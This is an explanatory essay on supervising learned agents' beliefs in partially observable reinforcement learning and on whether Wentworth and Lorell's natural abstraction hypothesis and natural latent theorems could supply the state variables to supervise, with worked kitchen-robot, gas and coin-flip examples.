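# Natural abstractions as targets for supervising the beliefs of learned agents

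## Belief supervision and the missing list of state variables

Belief supervision trains an artificial agent so that its internal state predicts chosen facts about its surroundings, such as where an object is, while the agent also learns its task. Researchers usually do this in simulators, where a programmer can copy out the true state of the simulated world and use it as a training label. The designer of a physical robot has neither a stored copy of the true state nor an agreed list of which facts the robot should hold beliefs about. The natural abstraction hypothesis, a conjecture from AI alignment research, suggests where such a list might come from. If different learners in the same environment converge on roughly the same high-level variables, a designer could choose belief variables from among them.

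### What it means for an agent to have a belief

Most agents see only part of their world. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which *Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Daley et al., 2020) describes as follows. At step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, which the agent never sees. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state with probability $T(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The agent then receives an observation $o_t$ with probability $O(s_{t+1}, a_t, o_t)$. One observation is rarely enough to identify the state, so the agent has to use its whole history of actions and observations, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

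The belief state is a way to compress that history. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, define it as the posterior distribution over the underlying state given the history so far. An agent that knows $T$ and $O$ can update it one step at a time:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{O(s', a_t, o_t)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a_t, s')\, b_t(s)}{P(o_t \mid a_t, b_t)}$$

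The sum carries the old belief forward through the world's dynamics. The factor $O$ then reweights each state by how likely the new observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a kitchen robot gives a 60% chance that a mug is in the sink and 40% that it is in the cupboard. It opens the cupboard and sees no mug, but its camera misses one mug in five. The cupboard now has weight 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and the sink has 0.6, so after normalising the robot should put about 12% on the cupboard and 88% on the sink. It can then discard the history, because the belief state is a sufficient statistic, which means nothing else in the history would help the robot act better.

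Few trained agents run this equation. A typical one has a recurrent network that updates a vector of numbers, its hidden state, at each observation, and reward alone shapes what the vector holds. If acting well requires tracking the mug, the vector may come to encode something like a belief about the mug. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) describes recurrent policies as "implicitly constructing belief", and calls the usual hidden state opaque because no designated part of it represents the agent's uncertainty. A belief that arises this way is emergent. The designer did not specify it and can only look for it afterwards, typically with a probe, a small model trained to read a variable from another model's activations. For a supervised belief, the designer names the variable in advance, adds an output layer to predict it (the belief head),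 and penalises wrong predictions during training.

### The loss, and where the labels come from

The general form of belief supervision is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{belief}}(b, \hat{b})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, $b$ is the target belief, $\hat{b}$ is the belief head's prediction, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the designer cares about the second relative to the first. With $\lambda = 0$ only emergent beliefs remain. With a large $\lambda$ the network spends capacity on the chosen variable whether or not the task needs it. The formula is silent about where $b$ comes from.

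In the Belief-Grounded Network of Nguyen and colleagues, $\lambda$ is 1 and the belief loss is the cross-entropy $H(b, \hat{b})$. The entropy of the true belief does not depend on the network's parameters, so minimising this cross-entropy is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $b$ to $\hat{b}$, which is zero only when the head reproduces the true belief. The true belief comes from the simulator, where $T$ and $O$ are known and the update above can be computed directly. It is not needed at run time, because the policy takes only features of the history as input.

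The belief loss helped a lot on some tasks. In Hallway-2, a gridworld with very noisy sensing and movement, it raised a recurrent agent's final average return from 0.10 to 0.35. This equalled the return of SARSOP, a planner that uses a full model of the problem. In the easier Hallway, the return rose only from 0.50 to 0.54. The team also built three tasks in which a robot finger must find objects by touch. Over ten training runs, only the agent with the belief loss reached perfect success on all three in simulation, and its policies then succeeded 100% of the time on a physical arm with no further training.

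One of the comparisons complicates the conclusion that agents do better when they have accurate beliefs. On the touch tasks, an agent that received the exact belief as input did clearly worse than the agent that had to predict it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to sparse reward, since the first agent had nothing to learn from until it happened to complete a trial, while the belief loss gave the second a gradient at every step. Adding the belief loss to the first agent made up roughly half the difference, so some of the benefit comes from a denser training signal. The belief head and the action output are also separate readouts of the same features, so an accurate head does not establish that the policy acts on the belief the head outputs.

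The designers also wrote the list of states. In one touch task, the finger looks for two bumps on a 4×4 grid, and the hidden part of the state has 256 values, which matches sixteen possible cells for each bump (16 × 16). The list leaves out the texture of the bumps and everything about the table. Nguyen and colleagues argue that their loss does not depend on how anyone interprets the state, since a probability distribution means the same thing in every POMDP. They contrast this with Atari games, where earlier researchers had found that giving a learner the console's memory contents did not help. They are right about the form of the loss, but $b$ is still a distribution over a particular set of states, and a designer who described the table with different states would be training the agent towards a different $b$.

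Xiao proposes a version for agents that summarise their belief as a mean $\mu_t$ and an uncertainty $\Sigma_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{belief}} = \beta_\mu \lVert \mu_t - \mu_t^\star \rVert^2 + \beta_\Sigma \lVert \log \Sigma_t - \log \Sigma_t^\star \rVert^2$$

Here the starred targets are again posterior moments or other values that a simulator makes available. The test was a small guessing game in which each episode hides a label, +1 or −1, and the agent sees it through noise of unknown strength. The agent can commit to a guess or wait for another look, which lowers its return by 0.05. Supervision made almost no difference to return at the noise levels used in training (0.921 against 0.919). At higher, unseen noise levels, the supervised version did slightly worse (0.634 against 0.650), and its confidence was a little less well calibrated. This single-author preprint gives only weak evidence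 of harm, because it used three random seeds and the second figure had a spread of 0.015. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that correct labels for the correct variable can only help.

The theoretical results also all assume that the set of states is given as part of the problem. Cai and colleagues study training with privileged information, which is available during training but withheld in use. They prove that a belief-based algorithm finds a near-optimal policy from a polynomial number of samples when the learner can see the true states during training and the observations are informative enough about those states.

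### Three beliefs for a kitchen robot

Suppose the designer of a household robot is considering supervising three of the robot's beliefs: the temperature of the water in the kettle, the location of a mug, and whether the mug is clean enough to use. No published system corresponds to this example.

The kettle is the easy case. Cai and colleagues mention high-precision sensors as an alternative to simulators, and a thermometer in a test kettle would be enough. Two engineers who measured the temperature separately would record nearly the same labels.

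The mug's location is harder, though still manageable. A motion-capture rig in a test kitchen could supply coordinates, but the designer must decide whether coordinates are the right target. The robot may do better with "second shelf, behind the plates", and a belief accurate to the millimetre in one frame of reference can be useless once someone moves the shelf.

"Clean enough" raises a different problem. A good enough camera could measure a ring of dried tea in a mug, but whether the ring rules the mug out depends on who is about to drink from it. Two people in the same house may therefore label the same mug differently. A better sensor would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about how much dried tea is acceptable, not how much is there.

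Labels are missing to different degrees in the three cases, but the list of state variables is missing in all of them. The loss gives no reason for the robot to have beliefs about these three things rather than the weight of the sugar bag. More data would not supply the list, and neither would a perfect simulation. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made this point about trees in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains everything there is to know about the trees, but someone still has to specify which arrangement of molecules counts as a tree. Similarly, a simulation of every molecule in the kitchen would supply labels for the molecules but would not specify which of them make up the mug.

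### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's answer was that "tree" is a non-arbitrary way to group molecules. He had noticed that neural networks with different architectures and datasets, trained only to model images, often develop a simple internal feature, sometimes a single neuron, that responds to trees. He launched a research project on the idea in April 2021. Its eventual goal, stated in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021), is an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would identify the abstractions in an environment and represent them in a standard format. The output of a working thermometer would be very close to the missing list of state variables.

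In the podcast interview AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* he states the hypothesis in three parts. Many different kinds of minds in our world will converge on roughly the same abstractions. These are, for the most part, the abstractions that humans use. And they consist mainly of information that is relevant at a distance: noise wipes out most details of any small patch of the world before they can affect anything far away, and what survives is a short summary. His example is a water bottle, which has something like $10^{23}$ particles and a position that about six numbers describe. (The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that one also needs to know whether the lid is open. Wentworth agreed and added a few more numbers.)

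He wants this to be true because it would help with alignment. People care about windows and trees, and hardly at all about quantum fields, so a theory of abstraction would greatly narrow the search for what people value. It would also give researchers some idea of what to look for inside a neural network. As evidence, he cites how children learn words. There are so many possible "apple" classifiers for a one-megabyte image that he estimates learning the word by elimination would take about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ examples. A baby needs one or two, so something must already have narrowed the candidates. This is a fair argument that learners come with strong preferences among concepts, but babies share a brain design as well as a world, so it is weaker evidence that a robot would have the same preferences.

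*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, splits the hypothesis in two. The Universality Hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The Redundant Information Hypothesis is that a particular kind of mathematics, based on information that many parts of a system carry redundantly, describes those abstractions. Either could hold without the other. Belief supervision needs some form of universality, but it needs the mathematics only if the designer wants to find the variables by calculation.

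### What a canonical target has to do

The proposal is to supervise belief variables that a trained agent would have formed anyway. If it works, the belief loss sharpens a representation that the task was already producing rather than forcing in a foreign one, and the belief head reads out something the agent relies on. *Alignment By Default* contains the closest precursor to this idea. Wentworth imagined giving a supervised learner access to a model that already has a simple internal representation of some concept, then training the learner on imperfect labels for that concept. Reusing the existing representation may be the easiest way to score well, and a learner that does so ends up with something better than its labels.

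He also described how this goes wrong. The labels have to be good enough to pick out the right concept, but poor enough that the learner cannot fit them better by modelling the labelling process itself. *Alignment By Default* concedes that labels meeting both conditions may not exist. He was writing about human values, and he gave the supervised step a 10–20% chance of success even if the representation was there to reuse. A mug's location looks more like "tree" than like "human values", so its odds should be better. But a belief head for "clean enough", trained on photographs marked by hired raters, might learn what the raters tend to tick rather than what is clean enough.

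A belief variable that can play this role is a canonical target, and it has to meet three requirements.

The designer must be able to specify the variable, which requires a definition that other people could apply and a way to compute or measure labels before anyone looks inside the agent. Kettle temperature meets this requirement, but a feature that appeared in ten different networks would not if nobody could name or measure it.

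The list must also be the same for different learners. Erik and colleagues give the example of a rotating gear. One system might track the gear's speed and temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. Varying the weights gives a continuous family of variables, all equally well defined. For the hypothesis to hold, the variables that learners actually use must be roughly discrete, so that speed and temperature are on the list and the mixtures are not. Even then, the basic universality claim is only that each learner uses a subset of a common set of variables, and two kitchen robots might use different subsets. Good performance does not guarantee that an agent uses the common variables either. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth points out that an agent could behave optimally while encrypting its inputs and decrypting its outputs, with what looks like noise in between. He expects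 convergence to come from selection for robust solutions, but says that his mathematics did not yet address which agents would converge.

Finally, the trained agent has to represent the variable and use it. A robot that makes tea by waiting for the kettle to click off may never represent the water's temperature, and a belief head would then add a quantity the task doesn't need. An agent can also represent a variable without using it. A probe can recover the mug's location from activations that the policy ignores, so stronger tests change the internal variable and check whether behaviour changes too.

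No published work appears to have tested the whole proposal. Theorems about constructions called natural latents give conditions under which one learner's variable must be a function of another's, and many studies compare what separately trained models represent. The belief supervision experiments described above start from a list of variables that their designers wrote by hand. A full test would derive the variables from the environment, check that independently trained agents already represent them, and then test whether supervising them works better than supervising an equally accurate handwritten list.

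## How mediation and redundancy tie one learner's variable to another's

A designer who picks belief variables before training needs a reason to expect that the trained agent will hold them too, because two models can make exactly the same predictions with entirely different internal variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a learner can still be certain, without looking inside someone else's model, that its own variable is a function of the variables in that model. Their conditions are mediation and redundancy.

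### Two learners and two observables

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell call the learners Alice and Bob. Each has a generative model, a joint probability distribution over two observable quantities, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a latent variable. The learner never observes the latent variable but uses it to explain what it does observe. Alice's latent is $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's is $\Lambda^B$. Either can be a single number or a large collection of numbers.

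Alice's model $M^A$ and Bob's model $M^B$ must give the observables the same distribution:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^A] = P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^B]$$

Alice and Bob may disagree about everything else. Exact agreement is a demanding requirement for two learners with different data, and even small disagreements can cause problems. They also have to agree on what counts as $X_1$ and what counts as $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture these as two parts of the world far apart in space or time, though this isn't mathematically necessary.

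Finally, each learner's latent has to account for all the dependence between the two observables. Suppose rain in Leeds and rain in York are correlated, and Bob explains this with weather fronts crossing Yorkshire. His latent meets the condition if, once he knows about the front, learning whether it rained in Leeds gives him no further information about rain in York.

Alice wants to know whether $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$ for every latent that Bob could have under these rules.

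### The two conditions

The rule about explaining dependence is mediation. A latent $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ if they are independent given $\Lambda$:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

Wentworth and Lorell's example is a die of unknown bias. Early rolls help to predict later ones, but only through what they reveal about the bias, so the bias mediates. When independence holds only roughly, the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true joint distribution to the one that mediation would imply:

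$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} = D_{KL}\big(P[X_1, X_2, \Lambda]\,\big\|\,P[\Lambda]P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]\big) = I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The last expression is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits that $X_1$ still reveals about $X_2$ to someone who already knows $\Lambda$. (*A visual guide to natural latents* explains the subject in this second form.)

A variable $\Lambda'$ is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. The example here is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which any small patch of the bicycle shows. The error is a conditional entropy, the average number of bits someone would still need in order to specify $\Lambda'$ after seeing one observable:

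$$H(\Lambda' \mid X_i) \le \epsilon_{\text{red}} \quad \text{for } i = 1, 2$$

Mediation alone is easy to satisfy by putting more information into the variable, and redundancy alone is easy to satisfy by leaving information out. A natural latent satisfies both. Two well-separated chunks of gas at equilibrium in a sealed container show the difference:

| Candidate variable | Mediates? | Redundant? |
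| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the gas is above 50 °C | No | Yes |
| The temperature | Yes | Yes |
| The temperature and the result of an unrelated die roll | Yes | No |
| The position and speed of every molecule in the first chunk | Yes | No |

All of these hold only approximately. A gas at almost exactly 50 °C, for instance, could give different answers in the two chunks.

### A mediator determines any redundant variable

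The main theorem concerns any mediator $\Lambda$ and any redundant variable $\Lambda'$, whether or not they come from the same model:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$$

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) illustrates why this should be true by comparing $\Lambda$ to a pipe between $X_1$ and $X_2$. If information can get from one to the other only through the pipe, then any information present at both ends must have gone through it.

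Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem by manipulating diagrams of conditional independence. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* contains a shorter proof from standard inequalities, and the argument can run as follows. Start with the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains once $\Lambda$ is known, and divide it into the part that $X_1$ would remove and the part that it would leave:

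$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1, \Lambda)$$

Extra information never increases entropy on average, so the second term is at most $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$. For the first term, put $X_2$ alongside $\Lambda'$, which can only increase the mutual information, and then expand by the chain rule:

$$I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) \le I(\Lambda', X_2; X_1 \mid \Lambda) = I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid X_2, \Lambda)$$

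The first term on the right is the mediation error. The other term is at most $H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$, because no variable can provide more information about $\Lambda'$ than the uncertainty that remains once $X_2$ is known. Adding the bounds gives the theorem.

In the exact case, all three terms are zero, so $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$. In the approximate case, the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ given $\Lambda$ is at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$.

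Alice's and Bob's latents are in different models, but $H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B)$ is defined only under a single distribution that contains both. If Alice's latent is exactly redundant, this is not a problem, because $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $X_1$, which Bob's model already includes. Otherwise, one can use any joint distribution that leaves each learner's own model unchanged. The bound is the same for all of them, since no term on the right-hand side involves both latents. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* also mentions a version that uses the lengths of the shortest programs in place of entropies, for readers who find a joint distribution suspect.

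"Approximately a function of" here means low conditional entropy, and Wentworth and Lorell warn that this may not imply other senses of the phrase. For variables with finitely many values, low conditional entropy does mean that $\Lambda'$ can be guessed reliably from $\Lambda$. By a standard inequality, if $H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda)$ is $h$ bits, the best guess is wrong with probability at most $h/2$.

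### Smallest, largest and unique

Suppose that $\Lambda$ is a natural latent. It is redundant, so by the theorem every other mediator determines it. It is therefore the smallest mediator, meaning that any variable that explains all the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$ contains at least the information in $\Lambda$. In the gas example, the full state of a chunk and the temperature paired with a die roll are both mediators, and both determine the temperature.

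$\Lambda$ is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant variable and is therefore the largest one. The temperature determines anything one can learn from each chunk of gas separately, such as whether the temperature is above 50 °C.

Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they differ only in how they label the same information. For example, one learner might use Celsius and another Fahrenheit. If the latents are approximate, each has at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of entropy given the other.

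So if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of whatever latent Bob has. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that if Alice's latent mediates and she wants this guarantee for every latent Bob could have, her latent must be natural. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because once he knows $X_1$, it contains no further information about $X_2$. He could also use $X_2$. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, $X_1$ alone and $X_2$ alone must each determine it, which is the redundancy condition. By the same argument, if Alice wants her latent to be within $\epsilon$ bits of a function of every mediator, both of her redundancy errors must be at most $\epsilon$.

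This is a worst-case result, and the worst case is a learner that explains the weather in Leeds and York by memorising everything that happened in Leeds. Because of how people build and train them, real learners might all share some variable that isn't natural. The theorem only rules out a guarantee that learners will share such a variable however they are built and trained.

### Two thousand flips of a biased coin

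Wentworth and Lorell work through one numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and before flipping it, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and writes down the median, which is whichever side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two batches, the mediator $\Lambda$ is the coin's bias, and the redundant variable $\Lambda'$ is the median of the first batch.

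The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so one redundancy error is also zero. The second batch only nearly determines the first batch's median, because a coin close to fair can come up mostly heads in one batch and mostly tails in the other. Wentworth and Lorell calculate the other redundancy error by summing over all $1001^2$ possible pairs of head counts, and get 0.058 bits.

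The figure is easy to check. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03. The medians will almost certainly match unless the bias is within 0.03 of one half, in which case the second median is close to a fair guess and has about one bit of uncertainty. The bias has about a 6% chance of being that close to one half, so the error is about 0.06 bits.

With $\epsilon_{\text{red}} = 0.058$, the general bound is $0 + 2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave improving this to 0.058 as an exercise. The three-term form of the theorem gives that result directly, because one of the two redundancy terms is zero. A normal approximation puts the true uncertainty about the median, given the bias, at roughly 0.04 bits, so the general bound, which uses no facts specific to coins, is loose by a factor of about three.

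The median is redundant but far from being a natural latent. By the same approximation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits, and the median accounts for only 0.9 of them. Someone who knows only that the first batch was mostly heads could predict the second batch better by learning whether the first had 510 heads or 990. The better candidate is the bias itself, rounded to a precision that either batch can support.

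### Latents that contain noise

*Natural Latents: The Math* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) presented an earlier version of the theory with a weaker redundancy condition. It required only that, given either observable, the other provides no further information about the latent, not that each observable determines the latent. Wentworth and Lorell call latents defined this way stochastic, and those defined above deterministic.

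Under the weaker condition, stochastic natural latents are not unique. Given 1,000 flips of a coin, one stochastic natural latent might be the bias, and another might be the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033. Neither half of the flips gives any information about the rainfall, so including it doesn't violate the condition. A designer who used this definition could end up supervising an agent's beliefs about something unrelated to the coin. In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell call an older write-up based on stochastic latents mediocre, and blame an "ugly and confusing caveat" that they had to attach to everything.

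They hoped to show that the choice of definition doesn't matter much, because wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a similar error. They announced a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step that nobody could repair. A year later Lorell published a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. He had spent about a month getting language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. For any observables with finitely many values and any stochastic latent $V$, there is a deterministic function $\Gamma$ of the observables such that

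$$I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Gamma) + H(\Gamma \mid X_1) + H(\Gamma \mid X_2) \le C\,\big[\,I(X_1;X_2 \mid V) + I(V;X_1 \mid X_2) + I(V;X_2 \mid X_1)\,\big]$$

with $C = 1771$. The obvious worry about a proof that no human has followed is that it might prove a slightly different statement from the intended one. Here a commenter who had formalised the conjecture independently, without AI help, connected the new proof to his own version and it checked.

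The constant matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a constant of 1771 allows the deterministic one an error of nearly 1.8 bits, a bound that is useless for a yes-or-no variable. Contributors to the discussion have since reported lowering the constant to 96, which would reduce the allowed error to about 0.1 bits. Lorell's numerical experiments suggest that the true value of the constant is around 2.

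### The designer as Alice and the agent as Bob

For belief supervision, Alice is the designer, who picks a variable in advance, and Bob is the agent. The error bound includes redundancy errors from the designer's variable, which the designer can estimate from recorded data before training anything, and a mediation error from the agent.

The designer's variable doesn't have to mediate, because the proof never uses that property. Suppose the kitchen robot from the previous section has cameras in two opposite corners, so that $X_1$ is the left view and $X_2$ is the right view. The mug is on one of four shelves, and both cameras can see all of them, so the mug's shelf is redundant. It carries two bits if all four shelves are equally likely. It is far from being a mediator, because the two views also share the lighting, the kettle and whoever is standing at the counter. Even so, any internal state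 that mediates between the two views must determine which shelf the mug is on. The natural latent, if one exists, is the largest target with this guarantee, and any function of it has the guarantee too.

Whether the mug is clean enough is harder to determine from each view alone. A ring of dried tea may be visible from only one corner of the room, so the other view wouldn't even show whether the mug is stained. The designer could fix this by changing the observables, for example to a close look at the mug in the morning and another in the evening, with no washing in between. But neither look would show whose standard of cleanliness applies. What gets onto the designer's list therefore depends on the choice of $X_1$ and $X_2$, which the theory doesn't supply. A reader who reviewed *Natural Latents: The Math* listed as one limitation that the posts don't explain how to separate the observables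 from a general stream of data.

The agent's side is harder because a recurrent policy trained on reward has no probability distribution over camera images, so it doesn't quite fit the role of Bob. But the inequality holds for any random variable $\Lambda$, including the agent's hidden state. The designer can therefore use the hidden state as $\Lambda$ and measure everything under the true distribution of the environment. The designer still has to check whether the hidden state mediates.

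If the hidden state $h$ is a summary of $X_1$ alone, its mediation error has a familiar meaning:

$$I(X_1; X_2 \mid h) = H(X_2 \mid h) - H(X_2 \mid X_1)$$

This is how much worse, in bits, the best prediction of $X_2$ becomes when the predictor sees $h$ instead of all of $X_1$. If the best prediction from $h$ is within half a bit of optimal, $h$ is missing at most half a bit of any exactly redundant variable. The belief state of a POMDP is an ideal case. If $X_1$ is the robot's history and $X_2$ is its future observations under a fixed sequence of actions, the belief state keeps everything in $X_1$ that helps predict $X_2$, so it determines every variable that can be determined from either one alone.

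An agent trained to predict its observations is thus penalized for the information it leaves out, but an agent trained only on reward may not be. Suppose the two camera views share 50 bits of information and the robot's state records only which shelf the mug is on. This robot represents the target perfectly, but its mediation error is 48 bits. The target is a two-bit variable, so a 48-bit bound is uninformative, and the theorem can't be used to distinguish this robot from one that has ignored the mug.

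### Present in the agent but not represented

Even a perfect mediator may be of little use to the designer. The converse proof relied on Bob being free to use $X_1$ as his latent, and an agent can do the same. If a robot only saves the left camera's image, its state mediates perfectly between the two views. The saved image determines which shelf the mug is on, but no part of the robot's state represents the shelf, so anyone who wanted to know it would still have to solve the problem of finding mugs in images.

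This is possible because entropy measures how much information is missing, not how much work it takes to extract the information that is there. The theorem shows that some function maps the agent's state to the designer's variable, but that function may be arbitrarily hard to compute. The reviewer of *Natural Latents: The Math* described a related case, in which a learner with plenty of computing power drops the concept of a tree and keeps a complete catalogue of types of tree. The theorems still apply because the catalogue contains all the information about trees, but that information may not be easily accessible. The reviewer thought this was fine for communication and "less fine for interpretability".

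Uniqueness up to relabelling doesn't fix this either. The natural latent over two views of a kitchen, if one exists, is a single large variable that includes the mug, the kettle and everything else both cameras can see. The theorem doesn't restrict how a learner divides this variable into parts. Suppose $a$ is whether the mug is on the shelf and $b$ is whether the kettle is on. One learner could store $a$ and $b$, while another could store $b$ and a bit $c$ that is 1 when exactly one of the two facts is true. Both learners have the same information, because each one's variables can be computed from the other's. However, a linear probe applied to the second learner cannot recover $a$, because $a$ is the exclusive-or of $b$ and $c$, which no linear classifier can compute.

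A belief head is usually a small readout, so it has the same problem. If the information about the mug is present only as raw pixels or in some scrambled form, the belief loss has to build a new representation of the mug instead of sharpening an existing one, as proposed. The theorem also does not show that the policy uses the information.

### Limited bandwidth and robustness

Wentworth and Lorell argue in their paper's conclusion that learners will tend to represent natural latents and not merely contain them. They call the argument intuitive and add that convergence wasn't the paper's main focus.

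The first half concerns bandwidth. A system that predicts some observables from others, and has to squeeze the information through a narrow channel on the way, can't afford to keep all of $X_1$. The natural latent is the smallest variable that loses nothing relevant to $X_2$, so they expect such systems often to use it as the intermediate step. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* makes part of this more precise. For two observables, the argument rests on an identity:

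$$I(X_1;\Lambda) + I(X_2;\Lambda) = I(X_1;X_2) - I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + I(X_1,X_2;\Lambda)$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the information the latent carries about each observable. A bit that both observables share takes up one bit of storage but counts twice in this sum, while a bit private to $X_1$ counts once. A learner with a fixed number of bits, all used for information about the observables, maximizes the sum by minimizing the mediation error.

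That rules out the robot that saves whole images, provided the budget is tight. The budget may not be tight in practice, because a hidden state of a few hundred real numbers can hold far more than the location of a mug. Even a tight budget would limit only the amount of information, not its form. The bits $b$ and $c$ take up no more room than $a$ and $b$ (if the two facts are independent and equally likely to be true or false), so a tight budget wouldn't favour the version that a probe can read.

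The other half of the argument concerns systems that must keep working when any one input fails. Such a system can rely only on information that the other inputs also carry, and the natural latent is the largest variable of that kind. If the robot must choose the same action whether it sees the left view or the right view, its action is itself a redundant variable. The theorem then implies that the action is a function of the natural latent, whenever one exists. This limits what the action can depend on but doesn't require it to use everything in the latent, so a robot that fetches the mug and ignores the kettle satisfies the constraint, as does one that never moves.

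## When such variables exist, and how small disagreements break them

Every pair of observables has at least one redundant variable, a constant, because each observable alone determines it. A designer needs a variable that carries some information, and noise rules out most of those.

### Blocks with no overlap

Wentworth and Lorell give an exact condition for two observables to have a natural latent. Redundancy requires functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that

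$$f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \quad \text{with probability } 1$$

This is a deterministic constraint between the observables. Mediation then requires $X_1$ and $X_2$ to be independent given the constraint's value. Conversely, any constraint that leaves the observables independent meets both conditions. So an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them.

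*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrates the same condition with a table of the joint distribution, in which the rows are values of $X_1$ and the columns are values of $X_2$. An exact natural latent exists when the rows and columns can be reordered so that all the probability falls in blocks that share no row or column, with $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent inside each block. The latent is the label of the block.

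Suppose a household has porridge or eggs on the hob at breakfast, with juice or milk on the table. At dinner it has stew or rice on the hob, with wine or water on the table. If people at each meal choose their drinks without regard to the food, the meal (breakfast or dinner) is an exact natural latent between the hob and the table. But suppose that one evening in a thousand, somebody drinks juice with stew. Because juice now appears at both meals, the breakfast and dinner combinations no longer form separate groups, and neither the meal nor any other variable is an exact natural latent.

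### Two measures of common information

Information theorists studied both halves of this condition in the 1970s. Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much two people can agree on with certainty when each sees only one of the observables. The documentation for a Python library, dit's *Gács-Körner Common Information*, describes this as a game. The players can't communicate, and after each draw they must write down the same symbol. They try to make the entropy of that symbol as high as possible:

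$$K(X_1;X_2) = \max\{H(V) : V = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)\}$$

Wyner (1975), in *The common information of two dependent random variables*, worked from the other end and asked how simple a complete explanation of the dependence can be:

$$C(X_1;X_2) = \min\{I(X_1,X_2;W) : X_1 \text{ and } X_2 \text{ independent given } W\}$$

$K$ is the size of the largest exactly redundant variable, and $C$ is the size of the smallest exact mediator. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a forum post from June 2026, connects the two measures to natural latents. The mutual information $I$ always satisfies $K \le I \le C$, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

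They are rarely equal, because $K$ depends only on which combinations of values are impossible. It can be found from a diagram that links each value of $X_1$ to every value of $X_2$ that can occur with it. Two players who must always agree have to give the same answer everywhere in a connected piece of this diagram, so their most informative answer is which piece they are in. If every combination has some probability, however small, there is only one piece and $K$ is zero. An exact natural latent then exists only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, in which case it is a constant.

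In the post's example, $X_1$ is a fair bit and $X_2$ copies it, except that 1% of the time $X_2$ is a fresh coin flip instead. This lowers the mutual information from 1 bit to 0.955 bits, but lowers $K$ from 1 bit to zero. Real sensors have at least this much noise, so in practice natural latents are approximate, with near-zero probabilities in place of exact zeros. Temperature is a good natural latent for a gas because one chunk of the gas almost never gives an estimate of 10 °C while another gives 20 °C.

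### Two noisy sensors

Suppose a mug is equally likely to be in the sink or the cupboard, and two sensors report which. Each sensor is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The mug's location is then an exact mediator, but one reading leaves a lot of uncertainty about it:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

With no mediation error, the bound from the previous section is 2 × 0.47 = 0.94 bits, which is almost no guarantee for a one-bit variable like the mug's location. The bound is also not very loose. Another learner could use the first sensor's reading as its latent, and anyone inferring the mug's location from that latent would be wrong 10% of the time.

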